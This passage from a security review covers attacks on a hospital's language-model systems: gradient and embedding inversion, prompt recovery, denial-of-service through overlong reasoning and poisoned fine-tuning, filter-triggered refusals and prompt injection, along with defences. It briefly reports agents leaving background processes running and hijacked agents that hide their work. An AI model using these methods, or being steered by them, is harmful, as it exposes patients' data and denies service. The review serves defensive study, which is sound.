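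Secure aggregation would hide rather little for the three hospitals because each sum contains only three updates. If the server's operator colluded with one hospital, they could subtract that hospital's update to get the sum of the other two. The protocol also doesn't limit what the hospitals learn from the new weights. Du and colleagues add that cryptographic methods often require a lot of extra computation or communication.

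### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect what an observer sees. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the error signal above. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and then adds random noise. To protect against the server, a hospital has to add the noise before it sends the update.

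Balunović and colleagues tested adding noise to gradients without clipping them, on BERT with one sentence per batch. The table gives results from the better of their two variants at each noise level. Model quality is a correlation between the model's predictions and the correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Model quality | Words recovered | Word pairs recovered |
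|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.001 | 0.551 | 81% | 43% |
| 0.002 | 0.526 | 74% | 31% |
| 0.005 | 0.464 | 74% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 70% | 29% |

Adding enough noise to reduce the model's quality by a third still left most of the words recoverable. In an earlier test on images, Zhu and colleagues stopped their attack only with noise that reduced accuracy from 76% to 45%. By contrast, Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery from 78% to zero, while clipping alone made no difference.

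These results conflict less than they appear to. Gradient matching looks for the closest fit and gets gradually worse as noise grows, while exact methods rely on precise algebraic relations that even a little noise spread over every entry disturbs. Shrikanth and colleagues' measure also counts only perfectly recovered sentences, so a zero may conceal partial recovery. Petrov and colleagues leave attacks on DP-SGD to future work. Noise levels can't be compared directly between models because their gradients differ in size.

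None of the three tests converts its noise into a value of ε, so a hospital can't use them to choose a safe privacy budget. Filling this gap is more important than developing another attack. Differential privacy also has an advantage over secure aggregation, because it limits what the finished model can memorise. In *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a participant prompted two jointly trained models and obtained 23% of the targeted personal details from one and 29% from the other, without using gradients.

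Simpler defences have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues found that setting more than about 20% of gradient entries to zero stopped their attack, but sending gradients at half the usual precision did not. Eight-bit precision stopped it but cut accuracy to 54%. Du and colleagues are more optimistic about such processing, but they also studied images. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) proposes a defence designed for text.

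### Who trains language models this way

The practical risk depends on how many organisations exchange gradients computed on private text. Du and colleagues list Google's phone keyboard, healthcare and finance as applications of federated learning. Zhu and colleagues cite medical examples, including hospitals that jointly train models for treatment and analyse patient survival across countries. These uses are real, but a keyboard's word predictor or a survival model is very different from a chatbot with billions of weights.

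*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly says that the growing use of centrally pre-trained models limits the application of these attacks to larger models. A company that trains on its own machines also exchanges gradients between them, but an outsider would have to break into the data centre to see them, and could then probably take the text itself. Federated fine-tuning of large models may be more common than published examples suggest, since companies and hospitals have little reason to announce it. Until somebody surveys its use, estimates of the overall risk are mostly guesswork.

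### The amount of research in 2026

De Maio and colleagues cited six papers on gradient leakage in 2025. At least eight papers on attacks or defences for language models have appeared in 2026. Besides those already described, they include *TIGER* (2026), which returns to numerical optimisation but measures distance from the space of embeddings, and *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026), on privacy backdoors in federated fine-tuning. Judged by the number of primary studies, the attacks are no longer under-studied, but there is much less evidence on updates that combine millions of tokens, formal privacy budgets for text, and deployed systems.

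## Recovering private text from outputs and embeddings

Some attacks recover private text from a trained model's outputs or from stored embeddings. Unlike gradient leakage, they don't require access to the training process, which most attackers never get. Researchers often call several of these attacks "model inversion", although the attacks start from different information and recover different things.

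Suppose the hospital holds this note: "Anna Peeters, 54, takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Kidney function falling." The table shows what each attacker needs and gets.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Access to a model trained on the note, and some facts about Anna, such as her age and kidney trouble | A missing fact, such as the lithium |
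| Training data extraction | Access to a model trained on the note | Some or all of the note's wording |
| Membership inference | Access to a model and a copy of the note | Whether the note was in the model's training data |
| Embedding inversion | The note's vector, usually with access to the embedding model | The note's wording, or something close to it |

Embedding inversion is the only one of the four attacks that doesn't depend on what a model learned from the hospital's data, so it also works on a letter that arrived this morning. Membership inference can reveal private information even though the attacker already has the text. For example, if someone has a letter about Anna's broken wrist and finds that a psychiatric ward used it to train a model, they have learned something about her mental health. Wang and colleagues give a similar medical example.

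The table uses "model inversion" in a narrow sense. The broader sense includes inferring any hidden input, so embedding inversion is one kind of model inversion in that sense.

De Maio and colleagues define model inversion as extracting what a model memorised in pre-training. Their main example is a 2021 study in which Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then ranked the samples by how probable they were under GPT-2 and under a separate reference model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word training text, some of it containing personal information. This attack is training data extraction, and its ranking step works much like membership inference because it picks out the samples most likely to come from the training data.

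De Maio and colleagues also count a paper by Gu and colleagues as model inversion. It reconstructs sentences from their embeddings. Under the categories in the table above, one of the two papers they count as model inversion is about extraction and the other is about embedding inversion, so neither is about model inversion in the narrow sense. De Maio and colleagues complain that researchers use "memorization", "inversion" and "data leakage" interchangeably. Counts of papers under any of these names are therefore unreliable unless the reviewer also records what each attacker had access to.

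### Guess, embed, compare, correct

An embedding model φ turns a text x into a vector e = φ(x). Trying every possible text until one produces e would take far too long. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, presented a faster search called vec2text. Their attacker has the vector and can submit texts to the same embedding model. The search has four steps:

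1. A language model, trained on millions of texts paired with their vectors, guesses a text from e.
2. The attacker embeds the guess, which gives a second vector ê.
3. The program computes the difference e − ê and the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. Another language model takes the guess, both vectors and their difference, and writes a corrected guess.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 50 rounds. Different texts very rarely share a vector, so a cosine similarity of 1 means the guess is almost certainly exact. In one example, the target was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthplace and year of birth, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the fourth guess was exact.

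The table gives the share of texts that Morris and colleagues recovered exactly. For the results in the last column, the program followed several candidate texts at once and kept those closest to the target.

| Embedding model | Average length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0% | 41% | 92% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0% | 15% | 61% |
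| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 1% | 3% | 8% |

The 92% in the paper's abstract therefore applies to short Wikipedia passages and the most thorough search.

Exact recovery is also more than most thieves would need. Morris and colleagues tried the attack on 32-token extracts from real clinical notes, in which invented names stood in for the removed ones. They recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. Specialised terms such as "hypoxic" were harder to recover than general ones such as "transferred".

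Newer commercial embedding models also leak text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which took about two and a half days on five GPUs. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds and one candidate. It recovered 47% of health-related prompts, 25% of general prompts and 14% of Wikipedia passages, compared with 15%, 11% and 9% for the older GTR-base under the same conditions. OpenAI's model leaked more than GTR-base under this attack, though they trained each attack only once.

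The health result is weak evidence about patient notes because the prompts were questions and requests on health topics, and many may have had predictable wording such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with mismatched vectors, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the vector and how much from the language model's ability to guess common questions.

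### Inferring a hidden prompt

A similar approach can recover a prompt the attacker can't see, because the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens depend on the whole prompt. GPT-2 produces about 50,000 of these probabilities at each step, while a GTR-base embedding has only 768 numbers. In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), Morris and other colleagues studied reconstructing prompts from these probabilities, including those of Llama 2.

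Many APIs return only the text of the answer. If the hidden prompt stays the same, an attacker can send one request many times and estimate the model's output probabilities from how often each answer appears. The attacker could also train another model on known prompts and their answers to infer the prompt behind a new answer. This is likely to be less precise, because many different prompts can produce the same answer.

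*DeepInvert* (2026) tries to recover prompts from language models that obfuscate their embeddings for privacy. The attack improves by adapting to obfuscated text whose originals the attacker doesn't have. Without such text, its top guess was correct 34% of the time, about the same as InvBert, an older attack.

Researchers also classify this work differently. Wang and colleagues treat prompt stealing as a separate risk, unique to large language models, while De Maio and colleagues list prompt extraction through repeated queries under API security.

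In the hospital, a doctor who reads an answer is normally entitled to see the documents in the prompt. The danger is greater if other people can see the output. For example, a software supplier might keep a log of answers and token probabilities for debugging, with the prompts removed to protect patients. Someone with access to the log could still recover part of the prompts.

### A stolen vector database

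Saint-Luc, an invented hospital, embeds its procedures but not its patient notes, so a thief who copied its vectors would learn little about patients. If it also embedded the notes and stored their text next to the vectors, as many systems do, the thief could simply read the text. Inverting the vectors to recover the text matters when the vectors leak alone, or when the hospital sends only vectors to an outside company that runs the search.

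Long passages are harder to reconstruct. Morris and colleagues tested seven collections of texts, such as scientific abstracts and news, averaging 125 to 128 tokens. The reconstructions' token overlap with the originals was 52–65%, compared with 34–40% for the first guess. They tested nothing longer, and a discharge letter may run to 500 tokens. A hospital that splits its letters into small pieces to improve search therefore also makes them easier to recover. Doctors' search questions may be the most exposed because they are about as short as the prompts that Elaasar and Lopes recovered, so the hospital should also protect any log of query vectors.

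### When the thief doesn't know the embedding model

Vec2text needs access to the right embedding model, but keeping the model's name secret gives only limited protection. The length of the vectors already narrows the choice. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identify the model from search results alone. Their attacker has a list of candidate models and a copy of the documents being searched. The attacker sends a query to the target system, runs it through each candidate, and compares the two sets of documents:

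J = (documents in both sets) / (documents in either set).

The attacker rules out any candidate with J below 1 and continues until one remains. An outsider couldn't do this with patient notes, but could with a public collection such as PubMed papers if the hospital's system lets them search it.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assume an attacker who has only the stolen vectors and can't query the model that made them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the embedding space of a model the attacker has. It doesn't need texts paired with their vectors or texts that both models have embedded.

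This is possible because different embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. If two letters about kidney disease are close together in one model's space, they are probably close in the other's. Vec2vec trains a translator to meet three main conditions: a second network shouldn't be able to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

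On Wikipedia text, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the rate was below 30% for 11 of the 20 pairs and reached 100% only between two models built on the same underlying network, in either direction. The translators had also trained on a million Wikipedia vectors from the model treated as unknown, which a thief with only the hospital's vectors wouldn't have. Training on the stolen medical vectors instead might work better or worse.

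The thief also needs a lot of vectors. For one pair of models, the attack found the right match only 1% of the time with 10,000 vectors from the unknown model, but 81% of the time with 50,000. A small clinic's database might be too small for this attack, but a large hospital's probably wouldn't be.

Translation recovers topics better than wording. Jha and colleagues report extracting information from as many as 80% of emails, but that figure comes from the best pair of models on a sample of 50, and GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. One message about an expense report awaiting approval became a vague phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". For medical records, they ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by closeness to each translated vector. When the two models had different underlying networks, the top ten included a correct description for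 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation. Revealing a diagnosis this way would be a serious breach of a patient's privacy, even though the thief couldn't reconstruct the notes.

### Adding noise to the vectors

A hospital can add random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues tried this with GTR-base. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2%, while the reconstruction score (BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 80 to 10. Ten times as much noise made search useless. Morris and colleagues warned, however, that they had trained their attack model on clean vectors and that it might do better if trained on noisy ones.

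*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who adapts to the noise. In its setting, the embedding service adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, so vec2text compares a noisy target with a noisy guess. The difference contains the noise from both, which doubles the variance and misleads the correction step.

Their attack cleans the vectors first. Let z be the clean vector, y = z + noise the one the attacker sees, and h the cleaning program. The attacker can't measure the error ‖h(y) − z‖² because z is hidden. But if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a known statistical result gives the same value on average from y alone:

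‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, and div h(y) measures how much the program's output changes when its input changes slightly. A program that returns its input unchanged scores dσ², the expected squared size of the noise, so any useful cleaning must score lower. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

This raised the BLEU score by about 154% over vec2text on noisy vectors. If vec2text scored 10, as Morris and colleagues measured, the new score would be about 25, still far below 80. Noise still helps, but a hospital that tests only against vec2text will overestimate its protection. A hospital that adds its own noise to vectors from a public embedding model may have even less protection, because the attacker can get clean vectors from that model and train on them directly.

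*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies every vector by a secret factor. If the factor is a single positive number, this gives little protection, because the attacker can remove the factor by rescaling each vector to length 1.

### Access control

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings like the text they come from, and Elaasar and Lopes advise access controls and retention limits that match the source text. For the hospital, this means nobody should be able to read the vector of a note they couldn't open, and deleting a letter should also delete its vector. These measures don't depend on which inversion attack is best, so they should come before adding noise to the vectors. They can't stop an outside company that holds the vectors to run the search from recovering the text. A hospital that doesn't trust such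 a company with its notes shouldn't send it unprotected vectors either.

### Published attacks by late 2026

Embedding inversion is no longer short of primary studies. Raelijohn and colleagues compare six attacks published between 2023 and 2026, and the newer ones tend to need less preparation. For example, ZSInvert and Zero2Text don't need an inversion model trained for the target. All six require either access to the embedding model or some leaked data from it, whereas vec2vec requires only the vectors. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) continues the research on embedding translation with simpler linear methods. Some relevant work now appears outside security research, such as *ctELM* (2026), which decodes embeddings of clinical trials for constructive purposes.

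There is much less evidence on full-length clinical notes embedded with a current commercial model, which is the case that matters most to the hospital. Morris and colleagues used an older model and cut real notes to 32 tokens. Elaasar and Lopes tested current models, but not on clinical notes.

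## Denial of service and inflated running costs

An attacker can stop the hospital's assistant from working, or make it cost more than the hospital can pay, without recovering any private text. Flooding the server with requests would work, as it does against any website. A quieter method is to send the language model short requests that trigger very long answers.

### What an answer costs to produce

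The server first processes the prompt, taking its tokens together. For a prompt of n tokens, much of this work grows in proportion to n, but attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, grows with n². The server then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, so an answer of T tokens takes T passes, and each pass also reads the KV cache entries of all earlier tokens. The number of entries read over the whole answer is about

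nT + T²/2.

Suppose a patient's record fills a prompt of 12,000 tokens. A 500-token summary takes 500 passes through the model and about 6 million reads of earlier tokens. If an attacker stretches the summary to 32,000 tokens, the number of passes rises 64-fold and the number of reads about 146-fold.

The cache also occupies memory until the answer ends. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give its size per token as

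2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Heads are units that carry out attention in parallel, and the factor of 2 counts the two vectors each head stores per token. With 36 layers, eight heads per layer and 128 two-byte numbers per vector, a token takes about 147 kilobytes and a 32,000-token answer takes 4.7 gigabytes. The researchers ran a model with eight billion weights on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor and let the server use 90% of the memory. At two bytes each, the weights fill about 16 gigabytes. The remaining 27 gigabytes would hold five answers of 32,000 tokens, or more than 350 answers of 500 tokens.

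Many providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. Zhang and colleagues list March 2026 prices for a million output tokens: $15 for GPT-5.4, $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, $180 for GPT-5.4-pro and about $2.20 for DeepSeek-R1. At $20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 1 cent and a 32,000-token answer costs 64 cents. For a thousand answers a day, the longer length would raise the daily cost from $10 to $640.

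An attacker who uses their own paid account pays that bill, so the attack makes most sense when somebody else pays, as with a free service, a stolen account, or a document planted where another organisation's assistant will read it. Zhang and colleagues add that a dishonest seller could make its own model long-winded so that customers pay for more tokens. A hospital that owns its server, as Saint-Luc does, is not billed per token, but the attack still takes up its capacity.

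### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues divide excessive output into two kinds. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and would still stop normally, but it reasons or explains far more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the model has left the task, is no longer on course to stop normally, or both. It may, for example, repeat a phrase until the server cuts it off. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and one answer can begin as overthinking and end as drift.

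Models sometimes produce overlong or repetitive output without an attacker, so an attacker only has to push them towards something they already tend to do. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. Each time a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Some researchers think that models fall back on repetition when they are too uncertain to continue in any other way.

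A defensive program can recognise a repeated phrase fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell needless reasoning from the careful reasoning that a difficult question requires.

### How attackers prolong the work

The earliest of these attacks, sponge examples, drain energy without needing long answers. A team led by Ilia Shumailov published them in 2021. Some hardware saves work by skipping internal values that are zero, and sponge examples make fewer of those values zero. Researchers soon found small changes to a sentence that made translation programs end their output later. Zhang and colleagues list an 80-fold effect for one of these attacks, NMTSloth.

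Language models end an answer by generating a special stop token. If the probability of generating it were a constant h at every step, answers would average 1/h tokens. An average of 500 tokens corresponds to h = 0.2%, and an average of 32,000 to about 0.003%. In real models h varies, because they rarely stop mid-sentence and often stop after a conclusion, but an attacker can still try to keep it low. Engorgio (2024) uses the model's gradients to search for a prompt that makes the stop token less likely than the alternatives.

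Gao and colleagues tampered with fine-tuning instead, in an attack on GPT-4o that cost less than a dollar. A model told to repeat a word forever usually stops fairly soon because its training examples were short. Gao and colleagues found that a single poisoned sample could remove this limit. Anyone who can slip one letter and its summary into the hospital's fine-tuning data could try the same attack.

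OverThink (2025) needs no gradients or training data. The attacker places a decoy, such as a hard puzzle, in material that the model will read while answering a user's question. The model also works on the decoy but may still give the right answer, so the user may notice only the delay or the bill. In the hospital, the decoy could be in a referral letter.

*Chatter Attack* tries to lengthen a reasoning model's answers by making it doubt itself. It argues that attacks on the stop token are unstable because a single unexpected token can divert a long answer from its planned course, so it targets only the opening. A nonsensical-looking prefix of 20 tokens makes the model likely to begin with a short phrase that prompts second thoughts. Two further terms in the search keep the model's attention on that phrase and its next words uncertain. In the paper's main test, targeting the opening alone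 lengthened answers about 19-fold, and adding the two terms raised this to 31.5-fold.

This attack doesn't fit neatly into either kind of excess. It is meant to prolong reasoning, but in the paper's example, a model asked about a babysitter's pay used 16,384 tokens on an encryption puzzle it had hallucinated.

Attackers can also multiply work through agents, which can call tools and each other. CORBA (2025) spreads a self-copying message through a group of agents, which pass it on and keep one another busy. Other attacks work through the tools. Zhang and colleagues cite one from 2026 that expanded an agent's run to more than 60,000 tokens and raised costs by a factor of hundreds. LeechHijack makes an agent do the attacker's computing on the victim's budget while the agent's visible output looks normal.

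| Attack | What the attacker needs | Models tested | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | White-box access | Llama 3, Mistral and others | 8,192 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | One fine-tuning sample | GPT-4o | About 16,000 tokens, up from 500 |
| OverThink | Control of some text the model reads | o1, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 46 times the reasoning |
| *Chatter Attack* | White-box access | R1-7b, QwQ-32b, gpt-oss-20b | Up to 31.5 times the length |
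| *Chatter Attack*, second version | Black-box access | The same three | Up to 18.5 times the length |
| CORBA | A message to an agent | GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others | Blocked agents, with no length ratio |

### Reading the amplification figures

These numbers are hard to compare. In Zhang and colleagues' table of attacks on text models, nine of the eleven entries report exactly 8,192 tokens. That is probably the longest answer the experiments allowed, in which case the figure reflects that limit more than the strength of the attack.

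The ratio also depends on the length of the normal answer. The ratio of 31.5 comes from R1-7b, a small reasoning model, on school arithmetic problems that it normally answers in 424 tokens. Because the experiment stopped every answer at 16,384 tokens, the ratio could not exceed 39. QwQ-32b normally gives longer answers, and the same attack lengthened them 3.3-fold on those problems and 1.7-fold on MathQA, another set of maths questions.

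*Chatter Attack* also tested older methods on its three models. With four variants of OverThink, answers ranged from half to seven times the normal length, well short of the 46 times originally reported. This suggests that an attack tuned to one model can't be relied on to work on another. It doesn't refute the original result, which came from different models, and researchers presenting a new attack have some interest in older ones doing badly.

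The effect on commercial services was smaller. Prefixes developed on the small models made answers from OpenAI's o3 roughly two to three times as long. They lengthened DeepSeek-R1's answers by 24% on the school problems, where the margins of error overlap, and by 42% on MathQA. The black-box version lengthened answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro twelvefold on school arithmetic but only about threefold on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks. The average GDPval answer grew from 1,888 tokens to 5,703, which would raise its cost from about 4 cents to 11 cents at $20 per million tokens.

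"Black-box" also needs a qualification here, because the search scores each candidate prefix by the probabilities the model gives to particular tokens. The attacker needs those probabilities, which many APIs don't reveal, or some way of estimating them.

### What other users notice

Long answers cost money, and they can also deny service to other users, depending on how the server schedules requests. Older servers processed requests in fixed batches, so a short request had to wait for the longest one in its batch to finish. Modern servers use continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes.

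Wang and colleagues found that this protects other users rather well. With 50–75% of requests coming from an attacker who provoked very long answers, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. The researchers also proved that, on a server with spare capacity and free memory, one hostile request adds at most

(time to process its prompt) / (number of requests the server runs at once)

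to the average wait for a first token. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula. The slight slowing of later tokens has a different cause. At every step the processor must read the caches of all running requests, and they share the same memory connection.

*Chatter Attack* reports serious harm when only 10% of requests are hostile, which seems to contradict this. In its simulated service, the wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens per second. Few users would notice an extra 18 milliseconds, and a 500-token summary would take about eight seconds instead of six. The rise in the number of requests in progress, from 2.2 to 17.4, matters more because it uses up the spare capacity that the proof assumes. The service became badly congested when the share of hostile requests was larger.

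Memory is the main vulnerability because once the cache is full, new requests have to wait, and the server may evict a half-finished request and later redo its work. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the cache full. It increased the wait for the first token by 75 to 742 times and blocked some users for tens of seconds. They tested it on a single processor, and a provider with thousands would have memory that is harder to fill. The hospital has only one server, so it should worry more about its memory filling up than about any single long answer.

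### Turning the safety filter against its users

An attacker can also deny service by making a safety filter reject harmless requests. Many systems pass each request through such a filter, often a small language model that labels the request safe or unsafe, and refuse any request labeled unsafe. This attack is the reverse of a jailbreak, which tries to get harmful requests past the filter.

To do this, the attacker has to get some text into other people's requests. A prompt template that a whole ward shares would be a good place, because one altered line would then accompany every question. The added text need not be harmful. It only has to look harmful to the filter, much as an innocent email can land in a spam folder. Poisoning the filter's training data could have the same effect without changing any request. (A planted document can also make the main model itself refuse, which belongs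 with attacks on retrieval.)

This attack costs almost nothing to run, since a refusal uses far less computing than an answer. The server would look idle rather than overloaded while doctors complained that the assistant had become useless. A stricter filter makes the problem worse, so a security team that measures only how many harmful requests get through could weaken the service without noticing. The hospital should also count refusals, compare them between wards, and make it easy for staff to report wrong ones.

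Defences against long answers can create the same opening. *Chatter Attack* tests one rule that blocks an internet address for ten minutes after three consecutive outputs of more than 5,000 tokens. If the hospital used an outside service with that rule, all its staff might reach it from one address. Somebody who planted decoys in a few letters could then get the whole hospital blocked.

### Do output caps solve the problem?

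A cap on answer length is the simplest defence and costs nothing to run. If the server enforces the cap, an attacker cannot get around it by manipulating the stop token. At $20 per million tokens, a cap of 8,192 tokens limits the cost of an answer to about 16 cents, and a cap of 2,000 limits it to 4 cents.

*Chatter Attack* tested a cap of 8,192 and thirteen other defences or variants in a 50-minute simulation. Hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic and could come from 20 accounts and five internet addresses. The table shows some of the results.

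| Condition | Requests in progress | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Priority for trusted accounts | 15.6 | 27.0 | 56.3 |
| Spending cap, attacker uses many accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
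| Blocking, attacker uses one address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Blocking, attacker changes address | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| A second model judges the reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

The cap removed about three-quarters of the extra requests in progress and more than half of the slowdown. No defence restored normal service, as the paper stresses, but 71 tokens per second instead of 79 is a small loss, so a cap largely solves the problem for a single answer from a single model.

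A cap on the output of each call does less for agents, because an agent can make dozens of calls, each under the cap, and still use 60,000 tokens on one task. A useful limit would have to cover the whole task, including tool calls and any other agents the agent starts. An output cap also doesn't protect against prompts that take a lot of computation to process.

Token caps harm users who ask hard questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 5,980 tokens on one set of difficult computing tasks without any attack, so a cap of 8,192 would probably cut off a fair number of legitimate answers. A truncated answer can be worse than a short one, because if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the cap, the user pays for 8,192 tokens, gets no conclusion, and may well try again.

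Caps should therefore depend on the task. A discharge summary fits easily under 2,000 tokens, so few doctors would notice that limit. A specialist working through an unusual combination of drugs may need ten times as much. The hospital could let staff request longer answers and set a budget for those requests.

### Budgets, rate limits and scheduling

Rate limits did almost nothing in the simulation because the attacker sent only about two requests a minute, and the limit was 20. With 20 accounts, each account needed to send only one request every ten minutes. Rate limits count requests, but the damage in this attack comes from what each request does.

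A spending cap measures the right quantity, but only per account. In the paper, each account had a budget of about 100,000 output tokens, so 20 accounts had 2 million between them, and the attack needed perhaps 1 to 1.5 million. The budgets were therefore too large to stop it, and the result is weak evidence about smaller ones. Per-account caps would also work much better at the hospital, where opening 20 accounts requires 20 staff identities, than at a free public service.

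Scheduling that gives priority to accounts with a good record barely reduced the number of requests in progress, but it brought the wait for a first token down to 27 milliseconds, closer to normal than any other defence did. The paper counts this as a failure because the hostile requests still run. It might be a success for a hospital that mainly wants the emergency department's requests to get through, but newcomers, such as a locum doctor whose account has no history, wait longer.

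Some of these results may be unreliable. Stopping suspicious answers early made everything worse, and the paper's explanation is that later attack requests took up the freed capacity. But requests arrived at a fixed rate, and the average number in progress equals that rate multiplied by the average time each request takes, so ending some sooner should lower the number. The table gives no margins of error, so the result may be due to chance or a fault in the set-up.

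### Detecting loops and wasted reasoning

Loop detectors look for repetition and stop the answer when they find it. RecurrentDetector compares the model's internal state at each step with earlier states. Zhang and colleagues report that it catches 95% of loops, adds about a third of a millisecond, and raises a false alarm 2.59% of the time. At a hospital with 1,000 requests a day, that rate would wrongly interrupt about 26 answers daily, and if attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. RecurrentDetector also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed service can't install it.

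Loop detectors are designed to catch drift and do badly against overthinking. The simpler detector in the simulation, which measured repeated wording, caught fewer than 5% of the attack's outputs because the model kept reworking the problem in new words. The other, a second language model that judged whether the reasoning was excessive, missed up to 66%. Both checks ran only after an answer had finished and the server had done the work, so they could help only by temporarily banning the account.

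PD³F, a defence by some of the researchers who wrote the March review, combines scheduling with making the stop token more likely. The review reports that it detects three kinds of attack with more than 99% accuracy and raises legitimate users' throughput by up to 500%. In *Chatter Attack*'s tests on school problems, it cut the average length of answers under attack from 13,346 tokens to 6,698, still about 16 times the normal length. The review acknowledges that PD³F can mistake long but legitimate work, such as writing a large program, for an attack.

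Filters can also reject prompts that look unlike ordinary language, since automated searches for attack prompts often produce gibberish. Such filtering reduced the number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 11.0. In a hospital, it could easily block legitimate requests, because a hurried note full of abbreviations and drug names may look just as strange to a general-purpose model.

### Incidents and stolen accounts

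Real outages seldom have a clear cause. In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted its service soon after launching the R1 reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to heavy demand and underestimated reasoning costs, but they cite a Reuters report about DeepSeek limiting registrations because of a cyberattack. Demand and the attack may both have contributed.

Agents also waste resources by accident. Some agents that control a computer have started background processes with no clear stopping point, and those processes kept running on the server.

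Stolen credentials are a simpler threat than any crafted prompt. Criminals steal API keys and cloud accounts to use models, or sell access to them, at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. In the 2023 Sourcegraph incident that OWASP cites, an intruder used a leaked administrator token to raise usage limits so that other people could run the company's models for free. A thief who generates 100 million tokens a day at $20 per million adds $2,000 a day to the owner's bill, even if each answer is short and ordinary.

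Caps on answer length and loop detectors don't help against a stolen key. A hard monthly spending limit, an alert when use jumps, and keys that expire would contain the loss. With a spending limit, though, a thief who exhausts the budget also shuts off the assistant for the doctors. The hospital would do better to give each application its own key and budget, so that one stolen key can't stop all of them.

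### The amount of research in 2026

The review by Zhang and colleagues lists 46 attacks, counting one twice. Well over half concern image recognition, driving systems or other models that came before chatbots or work alongside them. Another 17 entries cover text and reasoning models. In an earlier survey, from May 2025, Xu and Parhi had already classed denial of service as one of their main types of attack, under a heading for availability and integrity.

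Researchers have studied attacks much more than defences. Zhang and colleagues point out that most methods for shortening a model's reasoning aim to save money on ordinary questions, and few of their designers tested them against an attacker. There is little work on how an agent's memory affects its costs, and almost none on defences for reasoning models that never stop.

Researchers also lack a common way to measure harm. The review recommends reporting the length and delay of answers, the load on the processor and its memory, and the number of requests the service can complete. Many papers report only length, which makes an attack look equally serious whether the server keeps running or fails. Tests on live services would help, but providers' rules restrict them.

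## Poisoned or blocked retrieval and stored memory

A single document can also deny service. If the hospital's assistant retrieves a planted letter, it may refuse to answer or give a wrong answer even though the server is running normally. A note the assistant saved in an earlier session can have the same effect.

### Orders and false statements

An attacker who plants a letter falsely stating that a patient's kidney function is normal is using knowledge poisoning. The attack would be prompt injection if the letter instead contained an instruction to the model, such as to leave the patient's kidney disease out of the summary.

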